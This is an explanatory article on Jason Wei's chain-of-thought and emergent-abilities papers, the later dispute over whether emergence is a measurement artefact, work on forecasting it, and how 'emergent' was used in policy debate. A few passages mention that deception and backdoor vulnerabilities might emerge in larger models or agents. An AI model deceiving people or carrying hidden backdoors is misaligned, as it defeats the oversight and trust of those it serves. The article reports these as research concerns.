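# Jason Wei's influence on AI research and debate: chain-of-thought, emergent abilities and the charge of hype

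## 2022: the two papers and where their terms came from

Jason Wei is an AI researcher who worked at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023, then at OpenAI, where he worked on the reasoning model o1, and later at Meta. In 2022, he was first author of two papers that made "chain-of-thought prompting" and "emergent abilities" common terms in AI. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its working before it answers. Emergent abilities are abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Both terms soon appeared outside research papers, in forecasts of what AI would do next and in arguments about its dangers.

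Both papers are about large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that people can then give tasks in words. Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train.

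As models grew, one measure of their quality, cross-entropy loss, improved very regularly. The loss is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. It follows a power law, L = aC⁻ᵇ, where C is compute and a and b are constants fitted to the data, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. On logarithmic axes, this curve is a straight line. Researchers call such a fitted curve a scaling law. A developer can fit one on small models and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this removes much of the risk of building bigger systems. But predictable loss does not guarantee predictable performance on any particular task, which is what most users care about.

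GPT-3 also made few-shot prompting popular. The user puts a few solved examples into the input, followed by a new question in the same format, and the model continues the pattern. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the older method, updates them by training further on many examples of the task.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Few-shot prompting worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and seven colleagues at Google Brain proposed adding a passage of reasoning between the question and answer of each example in the prompt.

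"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" opens with a figure comparing two prompts given to the same model. Both contain one example, about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, followed by a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the standard prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11, and the model wrongly answered 27. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the example also shows that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given this prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

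The main test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and they held the record of 55% of problems solved. They had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the training problems and trained another model, a "verifier", to judge whether a solution was correct. For each test problem, GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. Wei and his co-authors gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, eight examples that they had written by hand. PaLM solved 56.9% of the problems when the examples included reasoning and 17.9% when they didn't.

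| Model (parameters) | GSM8K, ordinary examples | GSM8K, examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (8 billion) | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The margin over the old record was under two points. The saving in effort was much bigger: eight examples did the work of some 7,500 training problems and an extra model. (OpenAI's code model, Codex, did better than PaLM on the same prompt, at 63.1%.)

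To find out why reasoning helped, the team tried three other prompts on LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with reasoning. When the model wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, it scored 6.4%, so extra computing time did not help by itself. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. The gain therefore seems to have come from writing out the steps in words before the answer. Reasoning examples written by two other members of the team worked about as well on GSM8K, but on a toy task about coin flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written them.

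Chain-of-thought prompting made small models perform worse. They wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. That figure is rough, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score in their own results. The researchers also warned that the written reasoning was not guaranteed to be correct, and they left open whether the network was really "reasoning" at all.

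### Emergent abilities

The other paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), followed in June, with sixteen authors from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina. It was a survey that mostly plotted other teams' published results against scale, and it proposed no new method or model. Wei and his co-authors called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...".

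They therefore argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models. A scaling law works because small models already show a trend. If every small model scores at chance, extrapolation would put the next model at chance too. Their graphs plot score against training compute. The curve stays flat near random guessing for a long stretch and then, past some threshold, climbs well above it. They called this a phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as melting.

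The first case was arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA until about 10²³ (68 billion). Because LaMDA needed about five times as much compute for the same skill, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability.

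I think a sceptical reader would find Word in Context the strongest example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". It tests whether a model can tell which meaning of a word is intended.

GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark with one example in the prompt, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the network's design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. That change proved unnecessary when PaLM, which had the ordinary design, rose above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and 540 billion parameters.

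Wei and colleagues extended the definition to techniques, calling a way of prompting or training emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting qualified, with a threshold of about 10²³ FLOPs on maths problems. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a plain-language summary that Wei wrote with his co-author Rishi Bommasani, gives 10²². A technique could also be emergent in a much smaller model. One on their list, for adding eight-digit numbers, began to help at 40 million parameters.

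The survey contains most of the objections that critics later raised. Several of the tests used exact match, which counts an answer as right only if all of it is right. A model that writes 5,182 when the sum is 5,183 gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense, so slow progress can look like a sudden jump. The team checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that LaMDA's cross-entropy loss was improving at model sizes where its score was still near chance. They did not think this explained emergence away, because scores that give partial credit also jumped on the three tasks where they tried them, as did scores on multiple-choice tests, where exact match is not the issue. The loss also did not show at what scale the jump would come. From 2023 on, the main dispute was whether the suddenness came from the model or the scoring.

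Scale was not the only thing that mattered. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA, at 137 billion, and GPT-3, at 175 billion, did not. Better training data and a different way of splitting up digits were possible reasons, but the cost had kept anyone from testing them separately. Deciding which tasks were emergent also took some judgement. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and acknowledged that "near-random" has no objective boundary.

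A short section of the survey covered risks. If useful abilities can appear without anyone having trained for them, harmful ones might too, such as inadvertent deception and hidden "backdoor" vulnerabilities. The survey presented these as possibilities for future models and included no curves showing them emerge.

In a blog post on his own website, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei listed 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 from an exam benchmark called MMLU, seven from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total depends a good deal on how one counts, since the 51 MMLU tasks are separate school and professional subjects within one multiple-choice test. Wei and his co-authors had asked in the survey whether more scaling might bring further abilities. In the post, Wei concluded that it would and called the idea "super exciting".

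### How much of this was new

Wei and his co-authors traced the idea of getting a model to show its working to a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and others, who trained a network to solve maths problems through steps in plain language. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly instead of writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Prompting a model for steps, without training it, also had precedents. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that a model forced to answer with its first word has to do all its computing in one pass, while a model that writes first has something like scratch paper. They credited GPT-3 users who had been guiding it through maths problems since 2020, some of them through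 the text game AI Dungeon. They gave a handful of demonstrations but no benchmark scores for the method. In one demonstration, with f(x) = x², GPT-3 split f(f(3)) into steps but arrived at 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

The closest forerunner also came from Google. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. They mostly used fine-tuning, but they also tried prompting alone. With four worked examples in the input, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% without the steps. This was few-shot prompting with intermediate steps, a month before the chain-of-thought paper. Maarten Bosma co-authored both papers.

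The 2022 team took an existing practice, moved it from algorithms and code to ordinary language, measured it across five model families and a range of sizes, and gave it the name that stuck. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from the end of 2022, similarly credits Wei's team with chain-of-thought prompting and Nye's with the earlier scratchpads.

"Emergence" has a much longer history. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his classic 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. In 2021 Bommasani and a large group at Stanford used the word in their report on "foundation models" for AI behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", without mentioning size. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, thought that definition fitted self-organising systems better and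 returned to Anderson's idea. He also worried that abilities such as hacking and deception could emerge with little warning.

The wording that Wei's team adapted comes from a January 2022 blog post, *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. In it, Steinhardt (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that came from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. Wei's team blurred this distinction in the survey. Its formal definition requires only that an ability be absent and later present, yet the team described the typical curve as a sharp threshold and used "phase transition" for the change in general.

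Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had described sudden emergence in print by February 2022, four months before the survey. They called it "abrupt, specific capability scaling" and used some of the same evidence as the survey. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, so these results don't show how steeply accuracy rose between them. Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a seasonal average of the weather, and performance on a single task to the weather on a given day, which can vary widely while the average barely changes.

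Wei's strongest claim to coining a term is therefore for "chain-of-thought prompting", which he shares with eight co-authors. For "emergent abilities", he and fifteen others supplied a short definition and a long list of cases. On his website, Wei says more modestly that his work "popularized" chain-of-thought prompting and emergent phenomena. He worked at popularizing them, and his CV lists seven talks in 2022 and three blog posts about the two papers, each post with a different co-author. The emergent abilities paper's usage prevailed over older ones. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a review of around 100 papers found that most of them equated emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as models or their training data grow.

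## 2023 to 2026: is emergence real, and can it be forecast?

In April 2023, ten months after the emergent abilities survey, three Stanford researchers offered a different explanation for its jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving smoothly, and that researchers' scoring methods had made the improvement look sudden. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

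Wei's team had considered the same possibility in 2022 and decided it explained only part of what they saw. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned it into a formula and tested it.

### The mirage argument

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. As loss falls, the chance p that the model gets any one token right rises smoothly. If the answer is n tokens long and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that the whole answer is right is pⁿ. The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures look like this:

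| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose a family of models moves down this table as it grows. The step from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 points of exact match. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. A plot of the exact-match column alone will show a flat line and then a steep climb. A small test makes the flat part even flatter, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will get zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

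Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors in real models are not independent. They used the formula as an approximation and tested its predictions in three ways.

First they tested four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. On that measure, the models improved steadily with size. With a bigger test set, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ implies.

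The second test covered BIG-Bench, including the cases that Wei had labelled by hand for his list of 137 abilities. In those labels, emergence appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the cases came from either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The team also found that LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

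For the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress and rebuild small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single images, but their scores jumped when they had to get several right at once to earn any credit. The test shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

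Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in their conclusion than their title suggests. They accepted that language models might have emergent abilities and said only that some claimed ones appeared to be mirages.

### Wei's reply

In May 2023, Wei responded to the criticisms in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, published on his website. He addressed them one at a time and wrote that they did not "convincingly debunk" emergence.

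Wei first argued that users want the right answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, Wei thought that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and unhelpful. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it doesn't answer the objection, because exact-match scores may still jump suddenly when accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

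Wei then turned from whether the change is sudden to whether it can be predicted. He agreed that a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to forecast the score that jumps, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He asked whether someone could take the loss and accuracy of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and work out its exact-match score from that. His own team had not managed it in 2022. The mirage paper did not settle the question, since none of its three tests forecast a large model's score from smaller ones.

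Wei did have evidence that some abilities appear suddenly. On a task that asks for words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve also bent sharply, so exact-match scoring wasn't turning a smooth trend into a jump. He repeated the survey's finding that partial-credit scores could jump too, and pointed to tasks on which models get worse over several sizes and then suddenly improve. The formula pⁿ can't produce that pattern if p rises steadily. These examples answer the mirage argument, but only for the tasks concerned.

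Other critics had attributed the apparent jumps to the graphs' logarithmic axis for model size. Wei answered them by redrawing one graph with a linear axis, and he still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He added that a logarithmic axis suits model families whose sizes grow by multiples, as PaLM's do.

Wei conceded more to the critics who said that the graphs included too few models. He allowed that the curve might well be smooth with enough sizes in between, but replied that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat stretch. He wrote that some behaviours could be predicted from models with a thousandth of the compute, and others not even from models with half of it. He didn't cite a test for the second figure. This argument is about forecasting and no longer requires the change to be abrupt.

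### Do the jumps survive better measurement?

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) re-examined the mirage paper's evidence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and found it weaker than its reputation. They objected that token edit distance treats 2724 as only one token away from 9724, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, even though it is off by 7,000. They also noted that the graph with the enlarged test set plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. And they thought the cutoff for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent was too strict, because four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would together get 8.5, well below the cutoff of 100.

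The point about the cutoff is strong. The complaint about edit distance matters less, because a metric can be a poor test of arithmetic and still show that the models were getting more digits right. As for the steep rise, the two largest GPT-3 models in that experiment differ in size by a factor of 26, so no choice of metric can show how accuracy changed between those sizes.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They also tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at regular points during training. When they plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

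Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks, but on the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages) they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether the metric caused this threshold, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argued that this was meaningless because a model can improve its score without knowing anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The same reasoning undercuts the mirage paper's result for LaMDA. If the paper averaged its scores over the options, as Du's team suspected, only the largest LaMDA model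 beat random guessing on the four tasks shown.

This is the best evidence that some abilities have a threshold. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Du's team also checked continuous metrics on only the two exam benchmarks. The 2.2 figure applies only to their own training text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't always determine ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and others, who trained two copies of a Llama model further on new languages. The copies ended up almost equally good at predicting text but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests.

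Two newer studies in the same survey suggest how both camps could be partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the threshold, the networks split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. Sun and Wang looked at public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition in the overall trend on any of the twelve. This would be expected if Zhao's result holds for large models, because a trend over thousands of models averages out the jumps of individual ones. But full-sized models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Zhao's team approximated the experiment on real language by retraining parts of two small models.

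According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that required recalling facts about Hinduism and one about the grammar of nonsense words. Lu's team concluded that the emergent ability was in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and that training models to follow instructions had not given them genuine reasoning.

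This finding replaces a long list of mysterious abilities with a single, more familiar one. It fits the 2022 survey reasonably well, since most of Wei's cases were few-shot tasks. But it leaves open whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly, and at what model size. Berti and colleagues also doubt that the finding applies to later systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which do well on hard science and maths questions.

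The standard account of the dispute has changed little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still gives Wei's definition of emergence followed by the mirage argument, and describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

### Forecasting the scores

Researchers have made more progress on Wei's question about surrogate metrics. Chen and colleagues tried almost exactly the procedure he described. According to Berti and colleagues, Chen's team first predicted a larger model's loss from its compute, then predicted its task scores from that loss. Their relative error was about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

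The second step is the difficult one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why. The team, which included everyone who wrote the mirage paper, studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a model's probabilities become a score on each question. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Once the researchers compared that answer with the other options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the link further.

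Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a 40% probability on a question with four options. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model gets the question right. If all 60% goes to one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. Errors in predicting these probabilities don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in 2023, didn't restore the link with compute. A smooth metric is therefore not necessarily useful for forecasting, which supports what Wei had said about surrogates, at least for multiple-choice tests.

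Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often such forecasts could work. They found that only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy or jumped suddenly. Small changes in method could greatly alter the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had a different number of options. They stressed that this was the situation "under current practice" and that better techniques might improve it.

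All these methods need some signal from the small models, but in the case Wei cared about most, every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, called this problem "emergence prediction" and found a way to get a signal. When they fine-tuned a weak model on a task, it rose above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier, than it would with a prompt alone. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened. They fitted a curve to this shift, E = k·log(D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which the ability appears and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extrapolated the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate when a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

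Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the threshold from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On two other tests, they needed models with about half. They noted that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of its compute, but on tasks where small models already scored above chance. Their only forecast beyond the models they had was that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, so they could not check it.

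At the start of 2026 the field was still pessimistic about forecasting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) describes scaling laws for task scores as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss. The biggest advance came in November, when *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made benchmarks gradually easier until even weak models could answer some questions correctly. One version put the worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden. With half the words visible, models trained with as little as 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, models from the same family stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOPs.

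More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the team could fit one S-shaped curve to both. The curve is roughly σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the S-shaped function and the βs are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The full equation also has a floor, so the predicted score can stay flat up to what they call an "emergence point" and then rise, as Wei had described.

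Van Adrichem and colleagues also helped models by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word. With this method, and using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models of up to 10²² FLOPs. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

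That answers much of the question Wei asked in 2023, but the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and a family of models trained in the same way. The large models already existed, so the forecasts were tested against known results. The team also excluded families whose models all scored zero from its main comparison, because forecasting zero there would be trivial. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

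Ganguli and colleagues had already described the gap between predictable loss and unpredictable skills, but Wei and his co-authors made the failure of extrapolation part of the definition of "emergent". That gave anyone who wanted to show that an ability wasn't emergent a reason to try forecasting it. The people involved also overlap. Snell's team thanked Wei for comments on their drafts, and Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto co-wrote both *Hinted Scaling Laws* and the 2022 survey.

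By December 2026, researchers could often forecast a score on an existing benchmark with useful accuracy, sometimes from models that scored near zero on it. They had no comparable way to forecast abilities that nobody had yet written a test for.

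## 2023 to 2026: the terms in policy and risk debate, and the charge of hype

Few machine-learning papers have been cited as often as the one on chain-of-thought prompting. In June 2026 an online table of the most-cited NeurIPS papers, *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, listed 15,489 citations for it. Among the 2022 papers in the table, only OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback had more, at 18,387. Paper Digest's ranking, which is based on citations in research papers and patents, also places it second for that year (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). Fourth place went to a direct sequel, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the worked examples with the line "Let's think step by step".

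The emergent abilities survey came out in a journal, so neither ranking includes it. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, it has become the most-cited paper on its subject.

Citation totals depend heavily on the database. Rankless's *Jason Wei*, a profile built on the open database OpenAlex, shows 14 citations for the chain-of-thought paper and omits the emergent abilities survey. Wei's most cited work on that page is a 2019 paper on expanding small sets of training text, with 1,061 citations. Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, and warns that its records may be incomplete or mix up authors. Most of the missing citations probably belong to a separate record for the preprint.

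Google Scholar tends to give higher totals because it also counts citations in books and in preprints posted anywhere online, as Davide Castelvecchi explained in Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record* (2025). Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told him that raw counts were "crude metrics" and that some researchers had learnt to manipulate them.

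Even a perfect citation count wouldn't show whether the people citing a paper agreed with it. Schaeffer's team, for example, cited the survey to argue against it. Citation counts also miss most uses of "emergent" outside research, where the term spread widely and often without a reference.

### What policy writers meant by "emergent"

In policy and risk debates, people have used "emergent" to mean that an ability appears suddenly as models grow, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody designed it. An ability can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. In CSET's example, no programmer tells a language model that apples grow on trees, yet nobody is surprised when a model knows it. Forecasters can fail to predict even steady progress. In a forecasting competition that Steinhardt ran in 2021, researchers badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year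 later. A sudden rise can also be predictable, as the work on hints showed in 2026.

The differences matter for policy. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, regulators may get no warning before a harmful model follows a harmless one. If they are merely hard to predict, somebody has to test every new model instead of relying on a forecast. If nobody designed them, a developer's description of what it meant to build is a poor guide to what the model can do.

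The most famous use of "emergent" came in March 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". They didn't explain what "emergent" added to "unpredictable", and the letter's notes don't cite Wei's survey. Wei may not have influenced the phrase, since CSET lists five earlier works that used "emergent" for AI.

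The signatories' argument didn't depend on sudden jumps either. They worried that labs were racing to build systems that not even the developers could understand, predict or reliably control, which would be a problem even if progress were smooth. When the trade publication Computing covered the letter in *1000 researchers, CEOs*, it explained emergent capabilities as "unpredictable properties that arise from interactions within large complex systems", which is close to the word's meaning in complexity science. The article didn't mention that, for Wei, emergence was about comparing small models with large ones.

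Four months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made unpredictability one of three reasons for regulating the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called it "the Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and warned that dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected". The word "undetected" adds a separate worry, that a finished model may already have an ability nobody has noticed. Their proposals included testing models for dangerous capabilities, bringing in outside experts, and responding to new information about a model after its release. These measures make sense for abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, whether or not they arrive suddenly, so the mirage argument does little to weaken the case for them.

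Wei's survey had a more direct influence on *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023. The UK government prepared the paper for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park the following month. It reprinted one of Wei's figures and wrote in the caption that individual capabilities may appear "suddenly or unexpectedly" as developers use more compute, without specifying whether the graphs show sudden changes or unexpected ones.

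The government was more careful in the text. It explained that average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably, while some documented abilities had shown no improvement below a certain scale and then risen quickly. It added that "the interpretation of these examples is contested" but concluded that, "in any case", nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities more compute would bring. Wei had argued much the same in May, when he shifted his defence from suddenness to predictability. The conclusion was reasonable in 2023, but by 2026 it was out of date for many existing benchmarks.

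The discussion at the summit itself was much less careful. One roundtable, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, dealt with unpredictable "leaps" in capability as developers scaled up their models. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023), the participants expected models to produce further surprises "in ways that are not necessarily predicted or intended by their creators". The topic had widened from sudden change to anything unpredicted or unintended. The participants also pointed out that models would connect to other systems in more combinations than anyone could anticipate before release, which is a good reason to expect surprises but has nothing to do with a threshold of scale.

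Researchers have also used "emergent" more broadly than Wei did. Berti and colleagues wrote their 2025 survey partly to clear up what they called "definitional uncertainty", and they reviewed emergent abilities as Wei had defined them. They then discussed the emergence of harmful behaviours, such as deception, in language models and AI agents. Wei's definition matters little there, because a deceptive agent is worrying whether or not smaller models are honest.

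### The charge of hype

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google's AI. According to CSET, a voiceover said that some systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET replied that no scientific definition of emergence had ever included models teaching themselves. The programme's main example was a Google model that had supposedly learned Bengali without being trained on it. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's PaLM paper listed Bengali in the training data.

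Mitchell was criticising Google and the broadcasters, and Wei's survey does not support their claim. The survey defines emergence by comparing what models of different sizes can do, so an ability can be emergent in that sense even if the training text contains many examples of it.

In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni criticized researchers for repeating claims about language models, including that they have "emergent properties", without clear definitions or enough evidence. If the claim is that a model can do something it didn't learn from its training data, testing it requires searching that data for similar examples, which outsiders usually can't do because developers rarely release the data. Wei and his co-authors can reply that they never made this claim, though they chose a word that many readers understood that way. Readers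 also can't tell from their graphs whether a large model worked out how to do a task or had absorbed more examples of it.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, not the Mitchell who criticised Google) objected that a jump in a test score is not enough to show emergence. In complexity science, they argued, a system shows emergence when a simpler, higher-level description can replace a detailed description of its parts. An engineer, for example, can use temperature and pressure to predict what a gas will do without tracking its molecules. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would need to look inside the network and find a new, simpler organisation that accounts for the jump.

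CSET read the older meaning much more loosely, treating a system as emergent if its behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. Every ability of a neural network then qualifies, because people design only the network's basic structure and training procedure. Calling a language model's abilities emergent in this sense is correct but gives a policymaker almost no information. Wei's usage differs both from this one and from the Krakauers' and Mitchell's, under which calling an ability emergent is a strong claim that a benchmark cannot establish.

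Wei's best reply is that he and his co-authors said what they meant by emergence. They adapted a definition from Steinhardt that concerned scale, and made no claim about simpler descriptions inside the network. This answers the charge of error but not fully the charge of hype, because they also called the jumps "phase transitions". That term has some of the authority of physics, and they didn't show that anything like a physical phase transition, such as melting, was happening inside the models.

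CSET pointed out that Wei and his coauthors' formal definition of emergent abilities also fits gradual gains, which they didn't mean to include. For example, professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, but they acquired them through many small improvements.

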